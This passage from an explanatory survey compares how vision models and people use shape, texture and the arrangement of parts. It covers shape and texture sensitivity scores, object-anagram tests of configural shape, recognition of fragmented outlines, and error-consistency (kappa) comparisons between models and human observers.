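A correct category scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The measure scores shape and texture separately, so a model can score well on both.

Kim and colleagues tested whether 88 people could recognize the cues. The 66 who saw REFINED-BIAS images named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. The 22 who saw the original cue-conflict pictures named 78% of the shapes and only 42% of the textures. Agreement between participants on the textures was 0.80 for REFINED-BIAS and 0.29 for the older pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the second group had to find two cues in one picture while the first group saw each cue alone. Still, people evidently struggle to identify many of the original textures, which helps explain why they so rarely chose them.

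The table shows some of the sensitivity scores next to shape bias on the original pictures, all as Kim and colleagues measured them.

| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 (2019) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| BagNet-33 (2019) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, 2021 training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 20.5% |
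| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |
| CMT-B (convolution with attention, 2022) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 29.9% |

The BagNets' results are as expected, since a network with a 9-pixel window can hardly recognize an hourglass from its contours. The ordinary ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both cues, despite its strong preference for texture when the two conflict. The adversarially trained network had the highest shape bias in the table but recognized shapes from contours worse than the ordinary one did.

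The measures disagree most clearly about the newer training recipe. It left ResNet-50's shape bias almost unchanged, at about 21%, but raised its shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83. In the suppression study, the same recipe more than doubled the accuracy retained after fine shuffling.

Kim and colleagues also reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2. As the networks deteriorated, their shape bias on the original pictures rose, while their sensitivity to both shape and texture fell. Across CNN designs, shape sensitivity rose with receptive field size (a correlation of 0.94). Among ResNet-50s with different training, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

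REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. The shape and texture scores come from different categories, so 0.56 and 0.57 don't show that ResNet-50 would recognize the same object equally well by either cue. No picture combines conflicting shape and texture cues, so the "preference" the researchers compute from the two sensitivities is not the one that cue-conflict tests measure. They judged the benchmark partly by whether it responded to training methods as they expected. When they tried it on categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, methods meant to promote shape no longer produced a significant shift. The contour drawings also contain both local and configural shape, so a high shape score could come from either.

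### Shape with shading

Most cue-conflict pictures are made by altering a flat photograph, which makes it hard to remove an object's texture while keeping the shading that reveals its depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by rendering 100 digital models of objects from twelve angles and covering each with textures from other objects. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other. The other filled a flat silhouette with the texture. In both, the texture covered only the object, and the background was black.

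The tests covered three ResNet-50s with different training, a ViT and a Swin transformer, which limits attention to local windows. With flat silhouettes, the networks classified on average 35% of the images by shape and 27% by texture. With shading, the figures were 46% and 19%. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% without shading and 69% with it, compared with 22% in the original experiment.

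These results contradict the claim that networks of this kind always go mainly by texture, but they may understate texture's influence. The ten categories included mailboxes, bathtubs and mugs, whose surfaces are often plain. The original experiment used only textures that all four of its networks could recognize. The materials in each study probably favored the result it found.

People were still far better than the networks at identifying shapes. The 125 participants identified 87% of shapes without shading and 92% with it, but only 56% of textures without shading. They were explicitly told to name one cue or the other, so these percentages don't measure preference. Even if every answer that matched the texture had counted as a correct shape, no network would have equalled people. Participants answered with keys instead of icons and were still slower and less accurate on textures, which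 is further evidence that the original icons did not create people's advantage with shape.

Shading also seems to help people and networks for different reasons. People scored 95% on objects seen from familiar angles with or without shading, but at unusual angles shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading helped networks more at familiar angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. The averages fit this account, but networks might also gain less at unusual angles because their training photographs rarely showed objects from those angles.

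In a final experiment, they retrained only the last layer of the ViT to name shapes and ignore texture. Its accuracy on shaded images rose from 62% to over 95%. The earlier layers must already have contained most of the information about shape, and the original last layer had given it too little weight. The test included pictures from the training set, and both used the same 100 objects, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the retrained model would be on new objects.

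### Is the architecture to blame?

Kayyam (2026) defends the older view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam objects that the original cue-conflict pictures put texture in the background and that suppression never removes a cue completely. Kayyam also argues that CNNs that process an image in a single forward pass still favour texture when the pictures are cleaner, because their design causes the bias, and that more data won't remove it.

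The experiment behind this claim used images of 28 by 28 pixels. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 images in which squares were always striped and circles always dotted, so a network could learn to use either cue. The networks were then tested with the textures swapped, with only the shape, or with only the texture. They did almost perfectly when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, they classified by texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Preference and sensitivity therefore agreed when both tests used the same simple images.

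This is good evidence that small networks can ignore a perfectly reliable shape. It supports less strongly the claim that convolution is the reason, because texture alone also beat shape alone in a ViT and in a plain network with no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The whole picture would fit inside one BagNet-33 window, so the experiment doesn't test whether a large CNN can combine distant parts of a photograph.

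Experiments with training data suggest the opposite. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless as a clue. ResNet-50, an ordinary CNN, reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.0% on such pictures. BagNet-9 and BagNet-33, which see only small windows of the image, reached 10.0% and 48.9%. ResNet-50 had therefore learned to use information from wider areas. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias towards texture comes from ImageNet and not from the network's design. Kayyam replies that such training changes behaviour without changing the mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change.

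Some results support that reply. In tests by Kim and colleagues, training a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures as well as ordinary ones raised its shape bias from 22% to 37%. The same kind of training raised shape bias only from 56% to 58% on the flat rendered objects of Cutler and colleagues, which were made in a different way.

Kayyam's architectural remedies are unproven. A CNN in which only a few units can be active at once relied more on shape in the toy task, but the improvement did not carry over to textured digits and clothes. Another proposal is capsule networks, which explicitly represent how parts fit into wholes. *Are Capsule Networks Texture or Shape Biased?* tested several on cue-conflict images and did not consistently find the stronger shape bias that theory predicts.

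### Where the two camps differ

The dispute is partly about terminology. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most apparent shape bias to local fragments. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that CNNs depend heavily on local shape. Both descriptions fit a network that recognizes a flamingo by its beak. Kayyam counts this as a failure to perceive shape, while Burgert and colleagues count it as evidence against texture bias. Both accept that CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training depend more on small details than people do.

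If training is the main cause of the gap, better recipes should keep narrowing it, as they did between the two ResNet-50s, but if the architecture is the cause, those gains should not carry over to new kinds of pictures. The evidence favours a large role for training, since the same architecture gave very different results under different recipes. However, none of the studies tested one set of improved networks on enough kinds of pictures to rule out Kayyam's prediction.

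These tests also don't show how well a model uses configural shape. Shuffling changes the contours as well as their arrangement, and a contour drawing or a rendered object contains both local and configural shape. Pairs of images made from the same patches, like the wolf and the elephant, do separate the two, and the Configural Shape Score is based on such pairs.

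## Configural shape: recognizing an object by the arrangement of its parts

A model can score high on shape bias by relying on local contours, such as a cat's ears. To test configural shape, researchers therefore have to rearrange an object's parts without changing the parts themselves.

### Silhouettes put together the wrong way

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, scrambled the parts of silhouettes that CNNs of the time had classified correctly. This kept many of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and altered the fine contour, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* concludes from these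 tests that such networks use local contour features and seem to have no access to global shape.

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder made "Frankensteins" by cutting animal silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. York University's press release, *Study* (2022), reports that these images confused people but not CNNs. Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like did not help, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. Elder warned that a traffic-monitoring system with this weakness could misjudge risks to cyclists and pedestrians, who often appear as disconnected fragments behind other vehicles. The experiment did not test such scenes.

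Doshi and colleagues point out two limits of the flipped silhouettes. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a plain black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement. A Frankenstein bear also has no better label than "bear", since both halves come from a bear, so a network that keeps answering "bear" may or may not be sensitive to the arrangement.

### One set of patches, two animals

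In an object anagram, each arrangement of the parts has its own correct label. Doshi and colleagues used nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. They made each pair of images with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps.

1. They chose two animals, such as a wolf and an elephant, and a random rearrangement of the sixteen squares in a 4 × 4 grid.
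2. They wrote a prompt for each animal. Both prompts asked for a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so that texture would give no hint.
3. At every step, the generator estimated the noise twice. The first estimate, $\epsilon^{(1)}$, was for the canvas as it stood, with the wolf prompt. The second, $\epsilon^{(2)}$, was for the rearranged canvas, with the elephant prompt.
4. They put the second estimate back into the original order, an operation written $\Pi^{-1}$, and added the two:

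$$\epsilon = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\left(\epsilon^{(2)}\right)$$

The generator then removed noise according to this sum, so each square came to suit both animals. The finished picture was 256 pixels wide, and its 64-pixel squares formed a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

The main test has $N = 72$ pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to image $x$ and $y$ is the right answer, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

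$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals gets both images right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72. A model that ignored arrangement would score zero, because it would give both images the same answer and one of those answers would have to be wrong. Making a model less sensitive to texture therefore cannot by itself raise its CSS, although it can raise its shape bias.

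The two images are not quite matched, because the models receive only the central 224 pixels of each picture, and this crop trims different squares in the two arrangements.

### Scores from near zero to near human

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, from AlexNet to Google's SigLIP 2, released in early 2025. The table gives some of the scores, with the number of pairs each percentage represents.

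| Model | Trained on | Pairs solved | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 (2019) | labels | 2 of 72 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 (2019) | labels | 4 of 72 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | labels | 12 of 72 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | labels | 17 of 72 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 (2023) | images alone | 44 of 72 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (2023) | captions | 56 of 72 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (2023) | captions | 56 of 72 | 77.8% |

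People took the same test, seeing each image for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of noise, before choosing one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score. The paper shows that score only as a line in a graph and treats it as an approximate baseline.

The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.4% for the label-trained model and 75.0% for SigLIP, yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the arrangement of parts. The architecture can't be the main reason for the gap, because both models are ViTs of the same size. But their training differed in several ways. SigLIP was trained on captions instead of labels, and on many more images. It also classified images differently, by matching each one to the names of the animals.

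Doshi and colleagues attribute configural processing mainly to training objectives that make a model relate small views to the whole. DINOv2 has to match small crops of an image to large ones, and caption training ties crops to a description of the entire scene. Masked autoencoders, which fill in missing pixels, developed weaker configural processing. This explanation is plausible, but the highest-scoring models also trained on collections far larger than ImageNet, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the larger dataset.

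CSS and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The correlation used a corrected shape bias, the geometric mean of the usual score and the share of all images that the model names by shape. Stylized and adversarial training raised shape bias considerably with little or no gain in CSS. A model can therefore learn to prefer shape without getting better at recognizing whole arrangements.

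With only 72 pairs, a few lucky answers could change a model's rank, so the researchers made 1,440 more and tested all 86 models again. The old and new scores had a correlation of 0.99, but the new pairs were made by the same method and so share any peculiarities of the original pictures. The black paint may also have been unfamiliar to some models. The researchers reply that even low-scoring models could often name one animal of a pair, so the style alone does not explain their low scores.

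### Could a model read the seams?

Rearranging the squares creates new joins between them. A curve that runs off the edge of one square may continue as an ear in the wolf and as part of a trunk in the elephant. A model might learn to identify the animal from these joins without using the overall arrangement.

BagNets are a good test of this possibility. Their small windows can straddle a seam and take in details on both sides, but a BagNet cannot relate one seam to another. The three BagNets solved only two, one and four of the 72 pairs, despite doing well on ordinary photographs. If details at the seams were enough to identify the animals, the BagNets should have done much better.

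The control rules out reliance on narrow strips along the seams, but a model could still rely on larger parts. Four neighbouring squares cover 128 pixels, enough for an entire head in some pictures. A model could solve the pair by recognizing the wolf from its head and the elephant from its trunk. It would have to assemble the head from several squares, which is more than a BagNet can do, but it would not be using the arrangement of the whole animal.

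### Blocking distant patches

In a ViT, patches can exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block part of the exchange and see whether the score drops. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which cuts a 224-pixel image into its own 16 × 16 grid of much smaller patches. They restricted attention in one layer at a time. Each patch could exchange information only with patches up to one or two steps away, counting steps up, down, left and right, in one condition, and only with patches farther away in the other. The class token, from which the model computes its answer, kept its access to every patch.

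CSS dropped sharply and the class token changed substantially when only nearby patches could interact in a middle layer, but both stayed nearly the same when only distant patches could. Restricting early or late layers had less effect. The researchers infer that the early layers process patches locally, the middle layers update each patch's representation using distant patches, and the last layers gather the results. They also tested four sizes of DINOv2 by blocking interactions between distant patches in all layers before or after a chosen one. The middle layers again contributed most.

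One condition blocked far more exchanges between patches than the other. At most 13 of the 256 patches are within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. Allowing exchanges only within this range blocks about 95% of the possible exchanges, whereas removing only those exchanges blocks about 5%. Some of the difference in results may come from the number of blocked exchanges. The label-trained ViT-B/16 is a partial check on this, because the same kind of blocking disrupted it less, but it also had much less CSS to lose.

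Two steps span only 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram square. The experiment therefore shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's immediate surroundings, though not necessarily from the other end of the animal.

A second analysis, which covered all the models, including CNNs, measured how similar a model's internal responses were to two images. The two images shared only their squares, only the animal, or neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, images made of the same squares produced the most similar responses. After the midpoint, the animal began to matter, and by the last layers sharing the same squares made no difference. In ResNet-50, images made of the same squares produced the most similar responses through the last layer.

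Models with a higher CSS tended to show more influence from the animal in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and less from the squares (−0.70). The same held within the DINOv2 family, which was trained without labels, so a model doesn't need labels to learn to group pictures by overall shape.

### Keeping track of where things are

To use an arrangement, a model needs the position of each part as well as its content. The standard ViT adds position vectors to the patches once, before the first layer. Rotary position embedding instead rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position, so that the match between two patches reflects the distance and direction between them. Doshi and colleagues compared versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16, which scored 23.6% with the standard encoding, 51.4% with the rotary one, and 38.9% with another relative encoding. If the versions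 were otherwise trained alike, switching from the standard encoding to the rotary one was enough to more than double CSS. A model trained on labels can therefore score fairly high.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), a follow-up from the same Harvard group, traced how positions fare inside two models, a label-trained ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. It splits the vector for patch $p$ of image $x$, at any layer, into three parts:

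$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x)$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the average over all images and positions. The second is the average at position $p$ minus $\mu$, so it reflects only where the patch is. The remainder is the content part, which depends on the particular picture. The researchers computed these averages from 5,000 ImageNet images. Simple classifiers could not recover a patch's position from the content part, which suggests that the split worked, although more complex traces of position might remain.

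In DINOv2, the position vectors kept the layout of a flat grid through all twelve layers, so neighbouring patches in the picture had similar position vectors. In the label-trained ViT, the grid had collapsed nearly to a line by the fifth layer. The content vectors changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2, but remained similar between early and late layers in the label-trained model. The paper's interpretation is that the label-trained model mostly refines its representation of a part, such as an eye, while DINOv2 comes to represent the eye as part of a face.

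The method also separates attention by whether patches interact through content, position or both. Content accounted for most of the interaction in both models, but DINOv2 combined content with position more than the label-trained ViT did at every layer. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) use these findings and the blocking experiment to argue in *When Models See Wholes* that a high-scoring model preserves exact positions while its middle layers update the content of each patch using distant ones.

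The account fits the evidence, but the layer comparison covers only two models, which also differ in training data and patch size. The researchers did not repair the collapsed grid in the label-trained model to see whether its CSS would rise. The rotary encoding comes closest to such a test because it supplies position information again in every layer.

### What a high score is evidence for

CSS measures sensitivity in the previous section's sense, which is whether a model can use the arrangement of parts when nothing else identifies the animal. In an ordinary photograph, the fur and ears also identify a wolf, and a model with a high CSS might still rely on those instead.

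CSS seems to measure something that matters outside the anagrams. Across the 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found that CSS correlated more strongly than shape bias with accuracy on noisy images (0.81 versus 0.62) and with reliance on the main object instead of the background (0.76 versus 0.32). But models with more data and better training tend to do well on many tests at once, so these correlations don't show that configural processing makes a model robust.

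The test also differs from the case behind the safety claim, in which harmless foliage forms a forbidden scene. The squares of an anagram contain only strokes of black paint, so the image has no more obvious subject than the animal. A model could score 78% on this test and still report the foliage instead of the forbidden scene.

Finally, the 86 models were image encoders and classifiers, without a language model that writes replies. SigLIP's high scores are encouraging for the VLMs that use it as their encoder, because they show that encoding can preserve information about the arrangement of parts. The scores don't show whether the language model then uses that information.

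### Outlines broken into fragments

Anagrams rearrange an object's parts to test whether models combine distant information. Another test leaves the parts in place but makes each one almost useless by itself. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) did this by breaking the outlines of everyday objects into fragments. A single short line could belong to almost any object, so people or models must relate many fragments to recognize a pan, for example. Joining the fragments into a continuous outline is called contour integration.

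The experiment used 48 objects from twelve categories. Each object appeared as a colour picture, as a complete contour drawing and in nine fragmented versions, which contained from 12% to 100% of the largest number of fragments that fit along the outline without overlapping. Half of the 50 participants saw short line segments that followed the outline, and the other half saw round dots, called phosphenes, which have no direction. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and participants then chose one of the twelve categories.

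People were almost perfect on the colour pictures and complete contours. On the fragmented ones, they reached about 50% with only 35% of the fragments, where guessing would give 8.3%. Lonnqvist and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that doubling the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Doubling the fragments raised the accuracy of ordinary pretrained models by only about 3 points, and most of them stayed near chance. To check whether the models had useful information that their answers did not reflect, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal responses, using 120 extra fragmented images at each level. With the classifier, doubling the fragments added about 6 points. The models still fell short of people, even though people had no such training on fragmented versions of these categories.

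The researchers tested 1,038 models in this second way, including 514 they trained themselves. Training set size predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.33 for computation per image. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Architecture mattered little on average, which supports those who attribute the gap between people and models to training. But the study mostly compared existing models, and those with the largest training sets often also differ from the rest in their training objective.

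People recognized objects better from line segments than from dots, as expected if they join fragments that point the same way. Many models showed the same advantage, though usually a smaller one. This advantage tended to be larger in models trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59), and models with a larger advantage also recognized fragmented objects better overall. The researchers therefore argue that contour integration can be learned from data and need not be built into the architecture. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a conference abstract on a similar experiment, concludes that people can also recognize objects without contour integration.

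Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small ResNets on fragmented images, which raised their shape bias above that of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures. They take this as evidence that contour integration produces shape bias. But training on dots alone had the same effect, so the increase doesn't depend on learning to join segments by direction.

Among the models without extra training, GPT-4o, OpenAI's VLM from 2024, did best, with accuracy close to that of people. It could not have learned the fragmented images in training, because the researchers had made them themselves and had not yet published them. GPT-4o was the only full VLM in the study, but its result shows that at least one such model could recognize and name an object from scattered pieces of its outline two years before the current generation.

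## Error consistency: whether a model is wrong where people are wrong

GPT-4o named fragmented objects almost as accurately as people did, but it may have failed on different pictures. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time could miss the same tenth of the images or have no errors in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency, written κ (kappa). They adapted it from a statistic Jacob Cohen published in 1960, which researchers often use to compare people's answers to questionnaires.

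### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate observers agree on most images simply because both are usually right. κ corrects for this. An image counts as an agreement if both observers are right or both are wrong. If a person is right on a share $h$ of the images and a model on a share $m$, and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = hm + (1-h)(1-m)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

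$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 1 means the two are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts. Below 0, they tend to fail on different images.

Suppose a person and a model classify 200 pictures. The person gets 160 right (80%) and the model 140 (70%). By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the pictures. If this actually happens on 75% of them, κ is (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.34. They are then both wrong on 25 pictures, compared with 12 expected by chance.

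Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. In their model, one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some of the images and responds independently on the rest. If both observers have the same accuracy, κ equals the share of images on which the first copied the second.

κ takes no account of what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the model calls it a truck, the picture still counts as an agreement.

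### Why κ falls as accuracy rises

κ can be high only if the two observers are about equally accurate. In the example, the model makes 20 more errors than the person, so they must disagree on at least 20 pictures and κ can't exceed 0.74. When the model is the more accurate of the two, κ is highest if the person also missed every picture that the model missed:

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2h(1-m)}{h + m - 2hm} \qquad (m \ge h)$$

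The factor $1-m$ is the model's error rate, so the maximum shrinks to zero as the errors disappear. The table shows how quickly it shrinks when the person is right on 80% of the pictures.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that makes no errors agrees with a person exactly when the person is right, so their rate of agreement is the same as the rate expected by chance. Its κ is therefore 0, however similar its perception is to the person's. This makes a high κ a doubtful goal for an overseer that is supposed to catch people's mistakes.

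### The model-vs-human benchmark

Many published values of κ come from model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021. It has 17 sets of altered images. There is one set each of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and photographs repainted in artistic styles. The other twelve contain images with distortions such as noise, blur or reduced contrast, mostly at several strengths. Ninety people classified the images in a darkened laboratory, giving 85,120 answers in all. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose from 16 categories.

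For each distortion and strength, the benchmark computes κ between the model and each person who saw those images. It then averages these values over people, then strengths, then image sets to get the model's score.

People don't all make the same errors, so a model's score needs a human baseline. Wolff and colleagues put the average κ between two people at 0.43. Researchers call this the human-to-human ceiling, but a model could exceed it. A model that is right where most people are right and wrong where most are wrong can agree with each person more than two people agree with each other. Wolff and colleagues calculated from the recorded answers that the highest possible score is 0.674, for a model with 67% accuracy.

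Early CNNs were far less consistent with people in their errors than people were with one another. On the cue-conflict pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, three years older and much less accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors matched ResNet-50's far more closely than people's.

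By 2021 the best of 52 models were more accurate than people on most of the image sets, though none reached the human level of κ. People were still more accurate on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred images. On those five, Geirhos and colleagues could predict a model's κ almost perfectly from its accuracy. On the other twelve, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not have higher κ.

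The limit on κ probably explains part of this contrast. Improving a model that is less accurate than people brings the two accuracies closer together, which allows a higher κ, while improving a model that is already more accurate than people moves them further apart.

### How uncertain the published values are

Because κ depends on individual images, a few unusual ones can change it considerably. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the results many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated κ each time. In simulations with 400 images and a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the gap between people and models in the 2021 benchmark, where a single condition had only 160 to 640 images.

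Averaging over all 17 sets makes the final scores more precise. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 models, people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, which uses these human data. A CLIP model came first in Brain-Score's ranking by κ, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

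Klein and colleagues recommend showing each observer at least 1,000 images that are hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%. Above 90%, there are too few errors to compare reliably.

### More accurate than people on strange images

Distortions such as blur and noise are common in pictures on the web, so newer models may do well on them because they have trained on similar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One turns a photograph into a mosaic, replacing each tile with another picture of a similar colour. Another, called "glitched", shifts strips of the image sideways and misaligns its colours. A third covers the photograph with hundreds of small patches from other images.

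The study tested 58 vision models and two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in total, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The table gives accuracy for all six distortions together and for three of them.

| Observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (ViT, 2023) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
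| GPT-4o (VLM, 2024) | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (VLM, 2024) | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 38.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 29.1% |

The best model beat the best person overall, and both VLMs beat the average person. The best person still did better on mosaics, where a viewer has to ignore the content of each tile to see the whole.

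κ between the vision models and people nevertheless ranged only from about 0.15 to 0.45. (The paper's main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4.) Li and colleagues conclude that the models exceed human accuracy by using different information, probably including the background. At the highest strength, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still do better than people.

The accuracy results support that explanation better than κ does. Each image had only one person's answer, so Li and colleagues could not calculate how well people agree with one another on these images. If that agreement were close to the 0.43 of the older benchmark, the highest-scoring models would agree with people about as well as another person would. But it might be quite different, because these participants had more than ten times as long to look.

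### Grading distortions by how hard people find them

A single average can also hide how agreement changes as images get harder. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed 14 sets from model-vs-human and graded each distortion by its effect on people. They converted accuracy $a$ into $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 100%, and calculated

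$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where the bars mark averages and $s$ is the standard deviation for undistorted images. A blurred set and a low-contrast set with the same Δ are about equally hard for people, although they look nothing alike. The conditions fell into four groups, ranging from almost undistorted to so distorted that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group, because guesses contain no information about how someone sees.

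One study compared 31 models from before 2025 with people, using error consistency (κ) and misclassification agreement. The second measure is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer to images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. The two measures can diverge. When contrast was very low, people agreed on which images were hard but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

On moderately hard images, CNNs made more human-like errors than ViTs. On very hard images, the ViTs' errors were more human-like, and the CNNs' κ fell almost to zero for several distortions. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, although that baseline comes from only about four people per condition. The comparison also can't separate the effects of architecture and training, since CLIP learned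 from far more images than the CNNs did.

### Blurring the picture before the model gets it

In 2023 the model with the most human-like errors was Imagen, an image generator. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported a κ of 0.31 for Imagen, compared with 0.26 for ViT-22B. This seemed to support an old idea that people recognize objects partly by generating an internal picture of what they might be seeing.

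Wolff and colleagues suspected that Imagen's high κ, like its high shape bias, came mainly from shrinking each picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking, like blurring, is a form of low-pass filtering. They tested both on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a CLIP model from 2022 that doesn't generate images. Without changing the model, they either shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, or applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels.

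| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Parti (image generator, 2022) | 0.23 | 92% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator, 2022) | 0.26 | 93% | 69% |
| Imagen (image generator, 2022) | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| The same model, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| The same model, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

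Blurring raised the CLIP model's κ from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's, and closed more than half of its gap to people. κ rose for every type of distortion in the benchmark, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all the other models Wolff and colleagues tried also improved. Beyond a certain strength, though, more blur lowered κ, while shape bias kept rising.

They also used an optimization procedure to find the filter that produced the highest κ. Like blur, this filter kept mainly coarse information, and it reached a κ of 0.38. It was fitted and tested on the same images, so its small lead over ordinary blur is weak evidence that it matches human errors better.

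The blurred model's accuracy fell to exactly the human average, and similar accuracy allows a higher κ. But Imagen and Stable Diffusion were also about as accurate as people, and both had a lower κ than the blurred model. Matching people's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to produce the blurred model's κ, although it may account for some of the gain.

Imagen's advantage in κ can thus be explained without appealing to image generation. Shape bias is less clear. Stable Diffusion and Parti received images of 512 and 256 pixels and still scored above 90%, so shrinking images to 64 pixels can't explain their shape bias. Their κ, however, was no higher than ViT-22B's.

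### What the eye passes on in a fifth of a second

Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because the visual systems of the people in the benchmark also blurred the images. The eye's optics soften the image, the retina has a limited number of light receptors, and early neural processing removes more detail. The contrast sensitivity function describes the combined effect by giving the faintest stripes a person can detect at each level of fineness. When people have only a moment to look, they are relatively better at detecting broad stripes than fine ones.

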